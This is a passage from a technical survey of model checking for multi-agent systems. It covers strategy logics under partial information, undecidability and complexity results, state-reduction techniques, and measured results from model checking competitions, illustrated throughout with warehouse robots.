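When every agent sees the full state, a checker does not need to search through every strategy. It can work backwards from the goal and choose the best action in each state separately. When an agent sees only part of the state, it must act the same way in all states that look the same to it, including states where that action may be a bad one, so the checker can no longer treat the states one at a time.

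### Logics for what agents can achieve

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses questions about strategies. It replaces the A and E of CTL with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where C is a group of agents called a coalition. For two robots that share a floor with a forklift driven by a person, the formula

⟨⟨robot1, robot2⟩⟩ G ¬collision

means that the two robots have strategies that together prevent collisions forever, whatever the forklift does.

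The usual model is a concurrent game structure. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) defines it as a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions for each agent, a protocol that lists the actions available in each state, a labelling of the states with basic facts, and a function that gives the next state once every agent has chosen an action. For each agent *i*, a relation ∼ᵢ links states that look the same to that agent. Two histories look the same to an agent with perfect recall if they have equal length and look the same at every step. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ holds if each member of C has a uniform strategy such that φ is true on every execution compatible with those strategies.

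ATL refers to strategies only implicitly. Strategy logic names them, so its formulas can include "there is a strategy x", "for all strategies y" and "robot 1 follows x". It can therefore express a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by switching alone. Malvone notes that ATL can't express this property, which is useful when the robots belong to different companies with different goals. But strategy logic is much harder to check. With perfect recall, its complexity is non-elementary even if all agents see everything, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^n)), bounds the running time.

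### Two agents that print the same computation

Undecidability results for several agents predate ATL. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied distributed synthesis, the automatic design of distributed systems. The input is a temporal logic specification and an architecture (the processors and the connections between them). The task is to find a finite-state program for each processor so that the programs together satisfy the specification whatever inputs the environment sends. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every architecture and specification, whether such programs exist.

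Jacobs and Bloem (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis*, give the proof step by step. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A configuration is a full record of the tape, the machine's internal state and the position of its read/write head. In a warehouse version, two robots sit in separate rooms, and each has a bell and a printer. Neither can observe the other's bell or printout. The specification has these rules:

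1. Each time its bell rings, a robot prints one page, which must show a configuration of the machine. Its first page must show the starting configuration.
2. The environment may ring the bells separately or together, but only when both printers are idle, and neither robot may get more than one ring ahead of the other.
3. If the bells ring together and both robots have had the same number of rings, their pages must be identical.
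4. If the bells ring together and one robot is a ring ahead, its page must show the configuration that follows the one on the other robot's page.

Suppose the environment rings A's bell once and then rings both bells together. At the joint ring B prints the starting configuration, so by rule 4 A's second page must show the machine's second configuration. A can't tell this schedule from one in which the bells always ring together, so its second page has to show the second configuration in every case. The same holds for B with the roles reversed. If both bells now ring again, A's third page comes out beside B's second page and has to show the third configuration. Repeating this argument shows that each robot has to print the machine's entire run. The last requirement is that each robot eventually prints a halting configuration if its bell keeps ringing, so programs that meet the specification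 exist exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts.

The proof would fail with only one robot. That robot would print page five after page four, and an automaton with finitely many states can't store a page of unlimited length to compare the two. Two robots print their pages side by side. Because successive configurations differ only near the head, an automaton can compare the pages symbol by symbol while storing only a few symbols. The halting proof for POMDPs uses coin tosses to check the pages. Here the second robot makes the check possible, so the problem is undecidable even without probabilities.

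As with POMDPs, limiting agents to finite memory doesn't help if their memory can be any finite size. A finite program is enough whenever the machine halts, but the designer can't know in advance how large the program must be.

According to *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017), Finkbeiner and Schewe later proved that distributed synthesis is decidable exactly when the architecture has no information fork, meaning two processes that can each read some outside input that the other can't. For example, two robots whose cameras cover different aisles form an information fork if neither receives the other's camera feed. This criterion assumes that all processes move in step. Jacobs and Bloem report that if processes run at their own pace, the problem is undecidable for every architecture with more than one system process.

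### A Turing machine spread over possible executions

The inventors of ATL announced that model checking is undecidable for the logic with partial information and perfect recall, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Other researchers repeated the claim for years, but nobody published a proof until Dima and Ţiplea's *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). Their construction turns any Turing machine into a three-agent model in which the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok holds exactly when the machine never halts.

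The model treats the tape as a row of places: cell 1, separator 1, cell 2, separator 2, and so on. At the start of each execution, agent 3 chooses one place, and the rest of the execution contains only what happens there. The whole tape is represented only by the set of all possible executions. The row can be endless even though the model has finitely many states, because agent 3 can take arbitrarily long to choose.

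Agent 1 can't distinguish a cell from the separator to its right, and agent 2 can't distinguish a separator from the cell to its right. Suppose the machine's head is at cell 2 and has to move to cell 3.

| Place chosen by agent 3 | First half-step | Second half-step |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | Agent 1 has to play "move right"; the cell gets its new symbol and loses the head | Nothing changes |
| Separator 2 | Looks like cell 2 to agent 1, which also plays "move right"; the separator stores the instruction | Agent 2 has to play "move right"; the separator becomes empty again |
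| Cell 3 | Nothing changes | Looks like separator 2 to agent 2, which also plays "move right"; the cell receives the head |

Any other action leads to an error state where "ok" is false. To avoid that state wherever agent 3 has placed them, agents 1 and 2 have to simulate the machine correctly. Cells 2 and 3 belong to different executions, so no signal travels from one to the other. The head "moves" only because the strategies are uniform. If the machine halts, no action is safe at the cell that holds the head, so agents 1 and 2 can't avoid the error.

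For a single agent without probabilities, the subset construction is enough to decide whether some strategy guarantees an ordinary safety property. For two cooperating agents and one opponent, no algorithm can decide this in general. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that reaching a goal is also undecidable, even for one fixed formula stating that two agents out of three can eventually make a fact true.

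Dima and Ţiplea also observe that, when the machine runs forever, agents 1 and 2 can win with strategies that a simple program can compute. The difficulty is deciding whether the machine will ever halt.

### Memoryless strategies on explicit models

If agents use memoryless strategies, an explicit model has only finitely many strategies, so every ATL question becomes decidable. To check whether a coalition can keep ¬collision true, an algorithm can guess one action for each observation of each member, delete all transitions that disagree with the guess, and run an ordinary CTL check on what remains. The guess is no larger than the model and the check takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

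A formula about strategies can contain another one, such as "robot 1 can reach a position from which the forklift has no strategy to trap it". The algorithm first has to find the positions where the forklift *does* have such a strategy, and it uses both the yes and the no answers to decide the question about robot 1. The class Δ₂^P (read "Delta-2-P") contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may repeatedly call a solver for NP problems. Model checking ATL with memoryless strategies and partial information is complete for this class. The table gives the results that Malvone collects for explicit models. ATL* extends ATL by allowing any LTL formula after ⟨⟨C⟩⟩.

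| Logic and strategies | Full information | Partial information |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, memoryless | P-complete | Δ₂^P-complete |
| ATL, perfect recall | P-complete | Undecidable |
| ATL*, memoryless | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL*, perfect recall | Doubly exponential time, complete | Undecidable |
| Strategy logic, memoryless | Not listed | PSPACE-complete |
| Strategy logic, perfect recall | Non-elementary | Undecidable |

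Memory makes no difference to ATL when agents have full information, because the current state contains everything an agent needs to know. When agents have only partial information, model checking is decidable for memoryless strategies but undecidable for strategies that can use the whole history of observations. However, if a checker finds no memoryless strategy for a task, a robot that remembers more may still succeed.

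### The same questions on succinct models

Tools for multi-agent systems, such as MCMAS, take succinct descriptions of a system as input. If a robot observes 30 yes-or-no variables, it has about a billion possible observations, and a table of just one memoryless strategy needs an entry for each. The class NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) describes problems of this kind. It is the exponential counterpart of NP, so a proposed solution may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

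In 2015 Huang, Chen and Su claimed that checking ATL and ATL* on succinct models, with partial information and memoryless strategies, is NEXP-complete. In an October 2026 preprint, *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues argue that both halves of the proof are wrong. The proof that the problem is at least as hard as everything in NEXP uses a formula that looks only one step ahead, and He and colleagues point out that checking such formulas is only PSPACE-complete. The proof that the problem is no harder than NEXP uses an algorithm that alternates many times between "there is" and "for all", which NEXP doesn't allow.

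He and colleagues place the problem in P^NEXP instead. This class contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with repeated calls to a solver for NEXP problems. It is the exponential counterpart of Δ₂^P and arises here for the same reason, which is that evaluating nested formulas requires determining both where a coalition has a strategy and where it has none. Their hardness proof uses the problem of finding the largest binary number that satisfies a formula. Whether each digit is 1 depends on the digits before it, so each answer affects the questions that follow.

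The table also includes Coalition Logic, the part of ATL that looks only one step ahead. Under the objective reading, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ requires strategies that work from the actual state. Under the subjective reading, they must work from every state that any member of C considers possible. A robot that doesn't know which of two identical aisles it is in can reach the charger under the objective reading, because turning left works from its actual aisle, but not under the subjective reading, because turning left would fail from the other aisle.

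| Logic (partial information, memoryless strategies) | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic, objective | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Coalition Logic, subjective | Between NP and Δ₂^P | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL | Δ₂^P-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL* | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Strategy logic with knowledge operators | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

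AEXP(poly) resembles a debate with a polynomial number of turns, in which a debater can present an exponentially large object, such as a complete strategy, at each turn. For comparison, He and colleagues cite an earlier proof that ATL with *full* information is EXPTIME-complete on succinct models, although it takes polynomial time on explicit ones.

The correction doesn't change the basic outlook for tool builders, because NEXP-hardness already rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. But unless NEXP and P^NEXP turn out to be equal, it does mean that a tool can't settle every formula by searching for one large strategy table. He and his colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to help with their proofs, and the correction is provisional until other researchers have checked them.

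### Teams under uncertainty with a deadline

A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) adds probabilities. Several agents share one reward, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent chooses its actions from the history of its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots that push a box together and can't communicate all the time. A Dec-POMDP with a single agent is just a POMDP, so the threshold question, whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward, is undecidable over unlimited time here too. Bernstein and colleagues show that when there are fewer steps than states, this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, compared with PSPACE-complete for one.

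Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the goal is to cover a large square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Two agents claim to know a solution, and the environment questions them separately. It picks two squares at random and gives each agent the coordinates of one of them, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile. The team loses a point in any of these cases:

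- Both agents got the same square and named different tiles.
- The first agent got the top left corner and didn't name the required starting tile.
- The second agent's square lies directly to the right of the first agent's square or directly below it, and the two tiles don't match.

Neither agent knows the other's square, so to be sure of losing no points, both must answer from the same complete and correct tiling. A 1,024 by 1,024 grid has about a million squares, but telling the agents their squares' coordinates takes only 40 steps. The model stays small because it records only the relation between the two squares, such as "equal" or "adjacent", not their positions. A short Dec-POMDP can therefore encode a puzzle whose solution is exponentially long.

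A planner for a single agent can consider one sequence of observations at a time. With two agents, the right action for one agent after a given sequence depends on what the other does in all the situations that the first agent can't tell apart, so the planner has to choose both agents' whole policies together. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and Bernstein and colleagues expect exact planning to take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

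With three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the exact state. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it becomes NP-complete if, also, no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe. Robots meet this second condition if they work in separate halls and share only a delivery target, but not if they share an aisle.

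### Patterns of information that restore decidability

The undecidability proofs need two agents that each know something the other doesn't. If the agents form a hierarchy, in which each one observes everything the agent below it does, an algorithm can handle them one at a time. The better-informed agent can work out what the other knows, so the chain of beliefs about beliefs ends. A warehouse could have such a hierarchy if robot 2 received robot 1's camera feed as well as its own, and a central computer received both.

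Pnueli and Rosner found that synthesis for hierarchical architectures is decidable but non-elementary. Each level of the hierarchy can add another exponential. If each level turned *n* states into 2^n, a model with four states would have 16 after one level, 65,536 after two, and a number with almost 20,000 digits after three.

Later work has extended the pattern to richer specifications. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved a general theorem that transfers decidability from games with hierarchical observation to ATL*. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* identifies a similar decidable class for strategy logic, in which formulas may introduce strategies only in order of increasingly fine observation. A checker can recognise these cases in linear time, and an algorithm can also decide whether a Nash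 equilibrium exists in them.

Synthesis can also be decidable when agents exchange everything they know whenever they meet. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012) proves that, under some restrictions, an algorithm can decide whether working controllers exist if processes share their full histories when they synchronise and the connections between them form a tree. A server with several clients forms such a tree, but the problem is undecidable for it in Pnueli and Rosner's setting if each client has its own inputs. According to the paper, full sharing avoids "simple (and unrealistic) reasons for undecidability". *Adam*, a synthesis tool based on a related model called Petri games, uses the example of two robots that first meet to learn which machines are broken and then go to different working machines. Synthesis for Petri games with safety objectives, one environment player and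 a fixed number of system players is EXPTIME-complete, far below the non-elementary complexity of hierarchies. The full-sharing assumption suits robots that exchange logs at a charging station, but not robots that have to coordinate while out of contact.

Public actions, where every agent sees every action the others take, also restore decidability. Some facts can still be private, as in Battleships. For example, two robots might start with private order lists but observe each other's every move. Each can then work out how the other's knowledge changes, and neither can receive secret signals later. Both Turing machine constructions rely on such signals.

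Bounding the controllers' memory works for any pattern of information. If every robot's controller has at most, say, eight memory states, there are finitely many controllers, and a program can try them all or use a constraint solver. If the search finds nothing, the designer can raise the limit and try again, though this may never end, like the search for longer and longer POMDP plans.

Malvone favours a related approach called natural strategies. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, such as "if I know the aisle is free, enter; otherwise wait", and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The specification limits the total length of the list. Checking is Δ₂^P-complete if the rules refer only to the present, and PSPACE-complete if they can refer to the past. Such rules are easier to read than a table with 100 entries.

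### Systems with any number of agents

The results so far assume a fixed number of agents, but a company that adds robots every year would rather have one proof that covers every fleet size. Parameterised verification aims to provide such proofs. Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that this problem is undecidable in general, even when no information is hidden and the controllers are given in advance. Suppose each robot stores one cell of a Turing machine's tape and reacts only to its neighbours. A fleet of *n* robots can then simulate the machine for as long as it needs no more than *n* cells. For any one fleet, a checker can explore all the states and find out whether the simulation reaches the halting state. But the machine never halts exactly when no fleet of any size reaches that state, so a checker that covered every fleet size would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

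For some kinds of system there is a cutoff, a number such that a property holds for every larger system if it holds for all systems up to that size. Suppose the robots take turns to use a narrow aisle. They have identical controllers and pass a token around a ring, and only the robot that holds the token may enter the aisle. The specification is

for all robots i ≠ j: G ¬(in_aisle_i ∧ in_aisle_j)

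Jacobs and Bloem use a theorem by Emerson and Namjoshi which implies that checking rings of up to four robots is enough to prove this for every ring. Consider robots *i* and *j* in a ring of a thousand. The others form two groups, one on the way from *i* to *j* and one on the way back. Each group affects *i* and *j* only by delaying the token, and one robot can do that just as 500 can. Replacing each group with one robot leaves a ring of four.

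The same reasoning gives the other cutoffs in the theorem. A property of each robot by itself, such as "every robot that asks to enter eventually does", needs checking only in rings of up to two robots. For a property of a robot and the next one in the ring, the cutoff is three robots, and for a property of a robot, the next one and any other robot, it is five. Checking only small rings can greatly reduce the number of states to explore. If each controller has ten states, four robots have at most 10,000 joint states, while a hundred have up to 10^100.

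The theorem requires that the token be the only communication between the robots, that every robot eventually pass it on, and that the specification not use the operator X ("at the next step"). X is excluded because the truth of a formula that counts steps could depend on the size of the ring. Robots that see one another and swerve to avoid collisions violate the first condition. A designer can use a token for the narrow aisle and prove that part of the system correct for any fleet size, but the proof doesn't extend to the open floor.

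Cutoffs also help less with designing controllers than with checking them. Jacobs and Bloem adapted Pnueli and Rosner's proof to token rings and found that no algorithm can decide whether a suitable controller exists, even for a ring of two identical robots. They therefore search for controllers with a limited number of states and raise the limit step by step. In a small case study, this produced a controller that shares one resource among any number of clients.

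## Measured gains from state-reduction methods on fully visible systems

When the controllers are fixed and the checker can see every variable, an algorithm can always decide whether a finite system meets its specification. The obstacle is the number of states, since five 1,000-state robots can have up to 10^15 between them. Researchers have developed several methods that avoid storing the states one by one. Each helps greatly on systems with the right structure, but little or not at all on others.

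### Storing sets of states as diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores a set of states as a graph. Each node tests one yes-or-no variable and has one arrow for each answer. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at "in the set" or "not in the set". The tool merges identical parts of the graph and deletes tests that make no difference, so a set with a regular pattern takes little memory even if it contains a huge number of states.

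Clarke and colleagues describe how a checker can run the CTL algorithm directly on these diagrams, adding all the predecessors of a set of states in one operation. In 1992 Burch and co-authors reported the scale they had reached in the title of their paper, *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond*. Listing that many states at a million per second would take about three million years.

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of its variables. For example, a diagram might represent the set of states where two robots have the same position, with each position written as a 20-digit binary number. If each digit of robot 1's position is followed by the matching digit of robot 2's, the diagram has 62 nodes. If all of robot 1's digits come first, it has about 3.1 million, because it needs a separate branch for every position of robot 1. For some functions, such as the middle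 digits of a product, every order gives an exponentially large diagram. According to *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), this weakness on complex arithmetic led hardware verifiers to turn to SAT solvers.

### Skipping equivalent orders and equivalent states

If ten robots in ten separate halls each press one button once, the system has 2^10 = 1,024 states, one for each combination of pressed buttons. The robots can act in about 3.6 million orders, all of which lead to the same final state. Partial-order reduction explores only one of these orders, which passes through 11 states. In general, *n* independent one-step processes have 2^*n* states, but partial-order reduction may need to explore only *n* + 1 of them.

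Two actions are independent if neither can prevent the other and both orders lead to the same state. For the reduction to be valid, the specification must also not depend on the skipped states, as it would if it required robot 2 to press its button before robot 3 does. The search must also not postpone an action forever by going round a loop. Tools usually estimate independence from the text of the model and have to treat two actions as dependent unless they can show otherwise. The method therefore helps little when robots compete for the same aisles. Donaldson (2026) points out that even where it works well, the reduced state space usually still grows exponentially with the number of components.

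Symmetry reduction treats states as equivalent if they differ only in which of several identical components is doing what. If robot 1 is charging and robot 2 is carrying a package, the checker doesn't need to explore the same situation with the robots swapped. For *n* interchangeable robots, this cuts the number of states by a factor of up to *n*!, the number of ways to rearrange them. Five robots then have about 8.4 × 10^12 states to explore, which takes 135 terabytes and 97 days at the earlier rates, compared with 16 petabytes and 32 years without the reduction. Ten robots still have about 3 × 10^23 states.

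The saving shrinks if the robots are only partly interchangeable. In a token ring, a rearrangement has to keep the neighbours together, so only the *n* rotations count and five robots gain a factor of at most five. If each robot has its own priority, there is no gain at all. (Researchers have also adapted reductions of this kind to strategic properties such as those of ATL.)

### Pelánek's measurements

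Pelánek compared the gains researchers had claimed with the gains he and his colleagues could measure. His 2008 evaluation covers only explicit search, which stores states one by one, and is now mainly of historical interest.

He collected more than 100 papers from the previous 15 years. Only about 40 per cent of them compared a new technique with similar ones. Most reported that their technique cut memory use to between 10 and 50 per cent of what a full search needed. Some claimed a cut to less than 1 per cent, or an exponential gain, but the papers with better experiments tended to report smaller gains. The reported gains did not grow over the 15 years.

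He and his colleagues ran their own tests of state-skipping reductions on models supplied with the checkers Spin, Murphi and DiVinE, and on a few published case studies. They tested caching and compression on 120 models from a benchmark collection called BEEM.

| Method | Models it helped | Memory still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dead variable reduction (ignores values that will never be read again) | Nearly all | 10–90% |
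| Partial-order reduction | Some | 5–90% |
| Transition merging (combines successive steps into one) | Some | 50–95% |
| Symmetry reduction | Few | 8–50% |
| State caching (deletes some stored states and may revisit them) | Most | 10–30% |
| State compression | Most | About 60% |

The measured savings were usually smaller than the published ones. According to Pelánek, this is because researchers often used simple models with artificially high parameters. For example, a reduction that exploits symmetry looks better as the experimenter adds identical components. He also found that dead variable reduction saved about as much as partial-order reduction but had attracted far fewer papers, probably because partial-order reduction offers more theory to study.

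On realistic models, no single technique cut memory use to much less than 5 per cent of its original level. That is a reduction by a factor of 20, while one more warehouse robot adds a factor of 1,000. Pelánek recommends combining many simple techniques, which helps. But even if the best results for partial-order reduction and caching and the typical result for compression all occurred on one model and multiplied together, the checker would still need 0.3 per cent of the original memory, a reduction by a factor of about 330, which would not offset one more robot.

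Using more machines had a similarly limited effect. Twenty workstations typically explored a model four to six times as fast as one. For models too large to explore fully, the team compared nine ways of searching part of the state space for errors. Even the most successful was the best choice on only a quarter of the 54 models, and none could prove that a model had no errors.

### Leaving out detail and adding it back

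An abstraction is a smaller model that merges states and leaves out detail. If it allows every execution of the original, then a safety property that holds in the abstraction also holds in the original. The abstraction may also allow extra executions, so a counterexample found in it may not occur in the original. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement adds detail only when a counterexample turns out to be false.

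For example, two robots might share a narrow aisle, and each must take a lock before it enters and release it when it leaves. If each robot has 1,000 states and the lock has three (free, held by robot 1, held by robot 2), the full model has three million states.

1. The tool starts with an abstraction that records only whether each robot is in the aisle, which has four states.
2. The checker finds a counterexample in which robot 1 enters the aisle and then robot 2 does too.
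3. The tool replays this on the full model. Robot 2 cannot enter because robot 1 holds the lock, so the counterexample is false.
4. The tool adds the lock to the abstraction, which now has 12 states. The check succeeds, and the proof also holds for the full model.

The gain is large when a property depends on only a few details, but if it depends on almost all of them, the tool eventually rebuilds the full model. Clarke and colleagues credit this method and a related form of abstraction with making software model checking feasible.

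Refinement must end in a finite model, but it may not in a program with unbounded numbers. For example, a program might add 1 to two counters, x and y, for each package loaded, then subtract 1 from both for each package unloaded until x is 0. The specification requires y to be 0 at the end. The tool may exclude a false counterexample with one package by tracking whether x is 1, then one with two packages by tracking whether x is 2, and so on forever. Tracking whether x = y would prove the property, but the tool may never try it.

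### Using SAT solvers

Bounded model checking turns the search for a counterexample of length *k* into a logical formula. Clarke and colleagues give it in this form:

I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ F(sₖ)

I is true of initial states, R is true of pairs of states linked by a transition, and F is true of states that violate the specification. A SAT solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. In the three-cell toy corridor, there is no solution for *k* = 0 or *k* = 1. For *k* = 2, the solver finds (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), the same counterexample as the explicit search.

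The formula grows in proportion to the number of steps. Describing one state of ten robots takes about 100 yes-or-no variables, so a formula covering 100 steps needs about 10,000, even though the system can have up to 10^30 states. Memory is therefore rarely the first obstacle, but the solver may take exponential time.

A formula with no solution rules out counterexamples of only one length. A complete proof has to reach the completeness threshold, a length by which any violation would have appeared. After the designer's fix to the corridor, the threshold is 2 because the robot needs at most two steps to get to any reachable state. For larger systems, the thresholds that tools can compute are often far too large to be useful. Giacobbe and colleagues report that hardware engineers often settle for a bounded check, which guarantees nothing beyond the bound.

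The IC3 algorithm, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), can prove a property for executions of any length. It looks for an inductive invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and rules out a violation. The corrected corridor has this one:

*The cell number plus the charge is even, and the robot is not at the shelf with an empty battery.*

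Each move changes both the cell number and the charge by one, and refilling an empty battery adds two to the charge, so the sum of cell number and charge stays even. The designer's fix blocks the only step from an allowed state to the shelf with an empty battery. A robot with an empty battery must therefore be in cell 0, where the charger is. This proves the property without listing the reachable states.

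IC3 builds such a statement piece by piece. When it finds a state that could lead to a violation, it uses the solver to check whether the robot could reach that state in one step from any state not yet excluded. If not, it excludes that state and as many similar ones as it can. The formulas stay small because each covers only one step. The method works poorly when a system has no short invariant, or when each new piece excludes only a few states.

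### Checking components separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning checks one component at a time, using an assumption about the others. If robot 1 never collides as long as the other robots obey rule A, and a separate check shows that they do, then robot 1 never collides in the complete system. For the narrow aisle, the rule could be "no robot enters without the lock". If the rule and the lock take ten states to represent, checking five robots separately involves at most 5 × 1,000 × 10 = 50,000 states instead of 10^15.

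Someone has to find a suitable assumption, however. If the robots constantly swerve to avoid each other, an accurate assumption has to describe almost everything the others do, and the reduction disappears. Circular assumptions can also make proofs of liveness unsound. Suppose robot 1 eventually backs out of the aisle if robot 2 does, and robot 2 eventually backs out if robot 1 does. Both statements are true even if the robots block each other forever. Pelánek lists this method in his survey but did not measure it.

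### The two model checking competitions

Annual competitions now provide much larger comparisons than Pelánek could make. The Model Checking Contest represents concurrent systems as Petri nets, in which tokens move between places. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers six tools and 147 models in various sizes, which make 1,953 instances. Each run had 16 gigabytes of memory, one or four processor cores, and 30 or 60 minutes.

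Each percentage in the table is the number of correct values the best tool produced in that category divided by the number requested.

| Question | Best tool | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system reach a state with a given property? | Tapaal | 96% |
| How many tokens can a place hold? | ITS-Tools | 96% |
| Global properties, such as freedom from deadlock | ITS-Tools | 94% |
| LTL formulas | Tapaal | 93% |
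| CTL formulas | Tapaal | 74% |
| How large is the state space? | tedd | 70% |

The last category unsurprisingly has the lowest share, because a tool needs a representation of every reachable state to count them, but can often decide a formula without exploring the whole state space. The share in the CTL category also depends on the quality of the tools. Tapaal found 46,079 answers, including 13,900 that no other competing tool found, so a count based on the other tools alone would have made the problems look harder. The organisers report that the tools together computed 79 per cent of all values, but this figure seems to leave out values that only one tool found, since Tapaal alone computed 85 per cent.

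The Hardware Model Checking Competition tests model checkers on digital circuits. In its 13th edition, in October 2025, each tool had one hour, 120 gigabytes of memory and 16 processor cores per instance. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports the results for four tracks. Bit-level models describe a circuit as individual bits, while word-level models treat each multi-bit number as a unit and may include arrays, which represent memory.

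| Track | Instances | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | 330 | 274 (83%), rIC3 |
| Bit-level liveness | 264 | 220 (83%), nuXmv |
| Word-level safety without arrays | 330 | 267 (81%), rIC3 |
| Word-level safety with arrays | 310 | 165 (53%), Pono |

rIC3 is based on IC3. Between them, the tools left 86 of the 594 bit-level instances and 171 of the 640 word-level instances unsolved.

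In the bit-level safety track, a tool must also provide a certificate for each proof, which a separate program checks to guard against bugs in the model checker. Across the bit-level tracks, the checking programs rejected 9 of 992 proof certificates and 23 of 833 counterexamples. Checking took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours to find the answers. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025) likewise found that checking took a fraction of the total verification time.

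### Neural networks that propose proofs

Because certificates are easier to check than to find, a tool can use an unreliable method to look for them and still produce sound proofs. Giacobbe and colleagues use this approach for LTL properties of hardware by training neural networks.

Their certificate is a ranking function, which assigns a number to each combined state of the circuit and the automaton that accepts violating executions. The number must never increase, and it must fall each time the automaton leaves an accepting state. Because it cannot fall forever, no execution can visit accepting states infinitely often, so none violates the specification. For a robot delivering a package, the number could be the distance left to the shelf. If that distance falls at every step while the robot carries the package, the robot cannot carry it forever.

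The tool first trains a small network on random executions until it satisfies these conditions on every sampled step. It then rounds the network's parameters to make checking more efficient, and a solver checks the conditions for every possible step. If one fails, the tool adds the counterexample to the training data and tries again. A badly trained network may prevent the tool from finding a proof, but it cannot make the tool accept a false one.

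On 194 tasks with a time limit of up to five hours, the method completed on average 60 per cent more tasks than the academic checker ABC, 34 per cent more than nuXmv and 11 per cent more than the leading commercial tool. It was faster than the commercial tool on 75 per cent of the tasks. These are strong results for a prototype, though its developers chose the tasks and ran the comparison. The method needs a ranking function that a small network can represent. If the specification is false, no valid ranking function exists, so another tool has to find the violation.

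### Why solvers often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case

SAT is NP-complete, and checking succinct models is PSPACE-complete, but tools solve most competition instances. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* by measuring how solving time grows. They took 766 circuit models from the hardware competition's benchmarks and, for each one, generated a bounded model checking formula for every length from 1 to 100 steps, which gave 76,600 formulas.

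| Growth of solving time with the number of steps | Models |
|---|---|
| Linear | 333 (43%) |
| Polynomial, but faster than linear | 268 (35%) |
| Exponential | 148 (19%) |
| Unclear | 17 (2%) |

The exponential worst case occurs in about a fifth of the models, and no obvious difference in form identifies those models in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested several proposed explanations, but most failed. For example, industrial formulas tend to consist of densely connected clusters with few links between them, but this was equally true of the linear and the exponential models.

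Their explanation depends on how modern SAT solvers work. A solver tries values for the variables and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause so that it won't repeat the mistake. If the formula for 100 steps is cut at step 40, an interpolant is a statement about the state at step 40 that follows from the first part of the formula and contradicts the rest. In the corrected corridor, the invariant about the even sum is an interpolant at every cut. If a short interpolant exists at each cut, the solver can finish with one part of the formula and carry only the interpolant into the next, so each further step takes about the same amount of work.

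Zhang and colleagues call a sequence of such statements a proofdoor. On the linear models, the solver usually derived small proofdoors step by step. On the exponential models, the proofdoors they sampled grew exponentially, and the solver typically didn't derive them in order. Scrambling formulas from the linear models made the proofdoors larger and the solver slower. In a companion paper, they proved that a formula with a small proofdoor always has a polynomial-size proof, which an idealised solver can find efficiently. The worst-case theorems still hold, because they also cover formulas with no small proofdoor.

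The explanation is plausible for engineered systems, because a circuit or a locking protocol usually works for a reason its designer could explain briefly, and a brief reason often makes a short invariant. But the evidence for proofdoors is still mostly correlational, and the experiment used a solver with several standard features switched off. The experiment also increased the number of steps while keeping each circuit the same size, so linear growth in the number of steps doesn't imply that adding a sixth robot would take little extra computation.

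### How the choice of benchmarks affects the results

The percentage of instances solved depends on how the organisers choose them. Preiner and colleagues started with 20,532 word-level benchmarks. They removed 5,412 that every participating tool had solved within ten seconds, then limited how many could come from any one family. This makes for a better competition, but a score of 83 per cent is then not an estimate of how many real circuits the tools can verify. The score would be higher if the easy benchmarks were left in, and could be much lower if the circuits were larger.

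Results can therefore change a lot from one year to the next. In the arrays track, the tool AVR solved 200 of 321 instances (62 per cent) in 2024, according to HWMCC (2024), and 114 of 310 (37 per cent) in 2025, probably in large part because the two years used different selections of instances. The Model Checking Contest has a similar problem because many of its models come in a range of sizes, and the share solved depends on the largest size included. Its organisers limit the points each model can contribute so that models with many instances don't dominate the ranking.

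The contest's formulas also differ from those an engineer would write. The 2026 contest used 218,736 new formulas, or 112 for each instance, so most can't be requirements that someone needed to verify. Both competitions can include only systems that someone has already modelled in a suitable format and been willing to publish. Outside the competitions, Giacobbe and colleagues write that verifying even small circuit modules can take days, or may never finish.

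## Measured limits of tools for partial information and multiple agents

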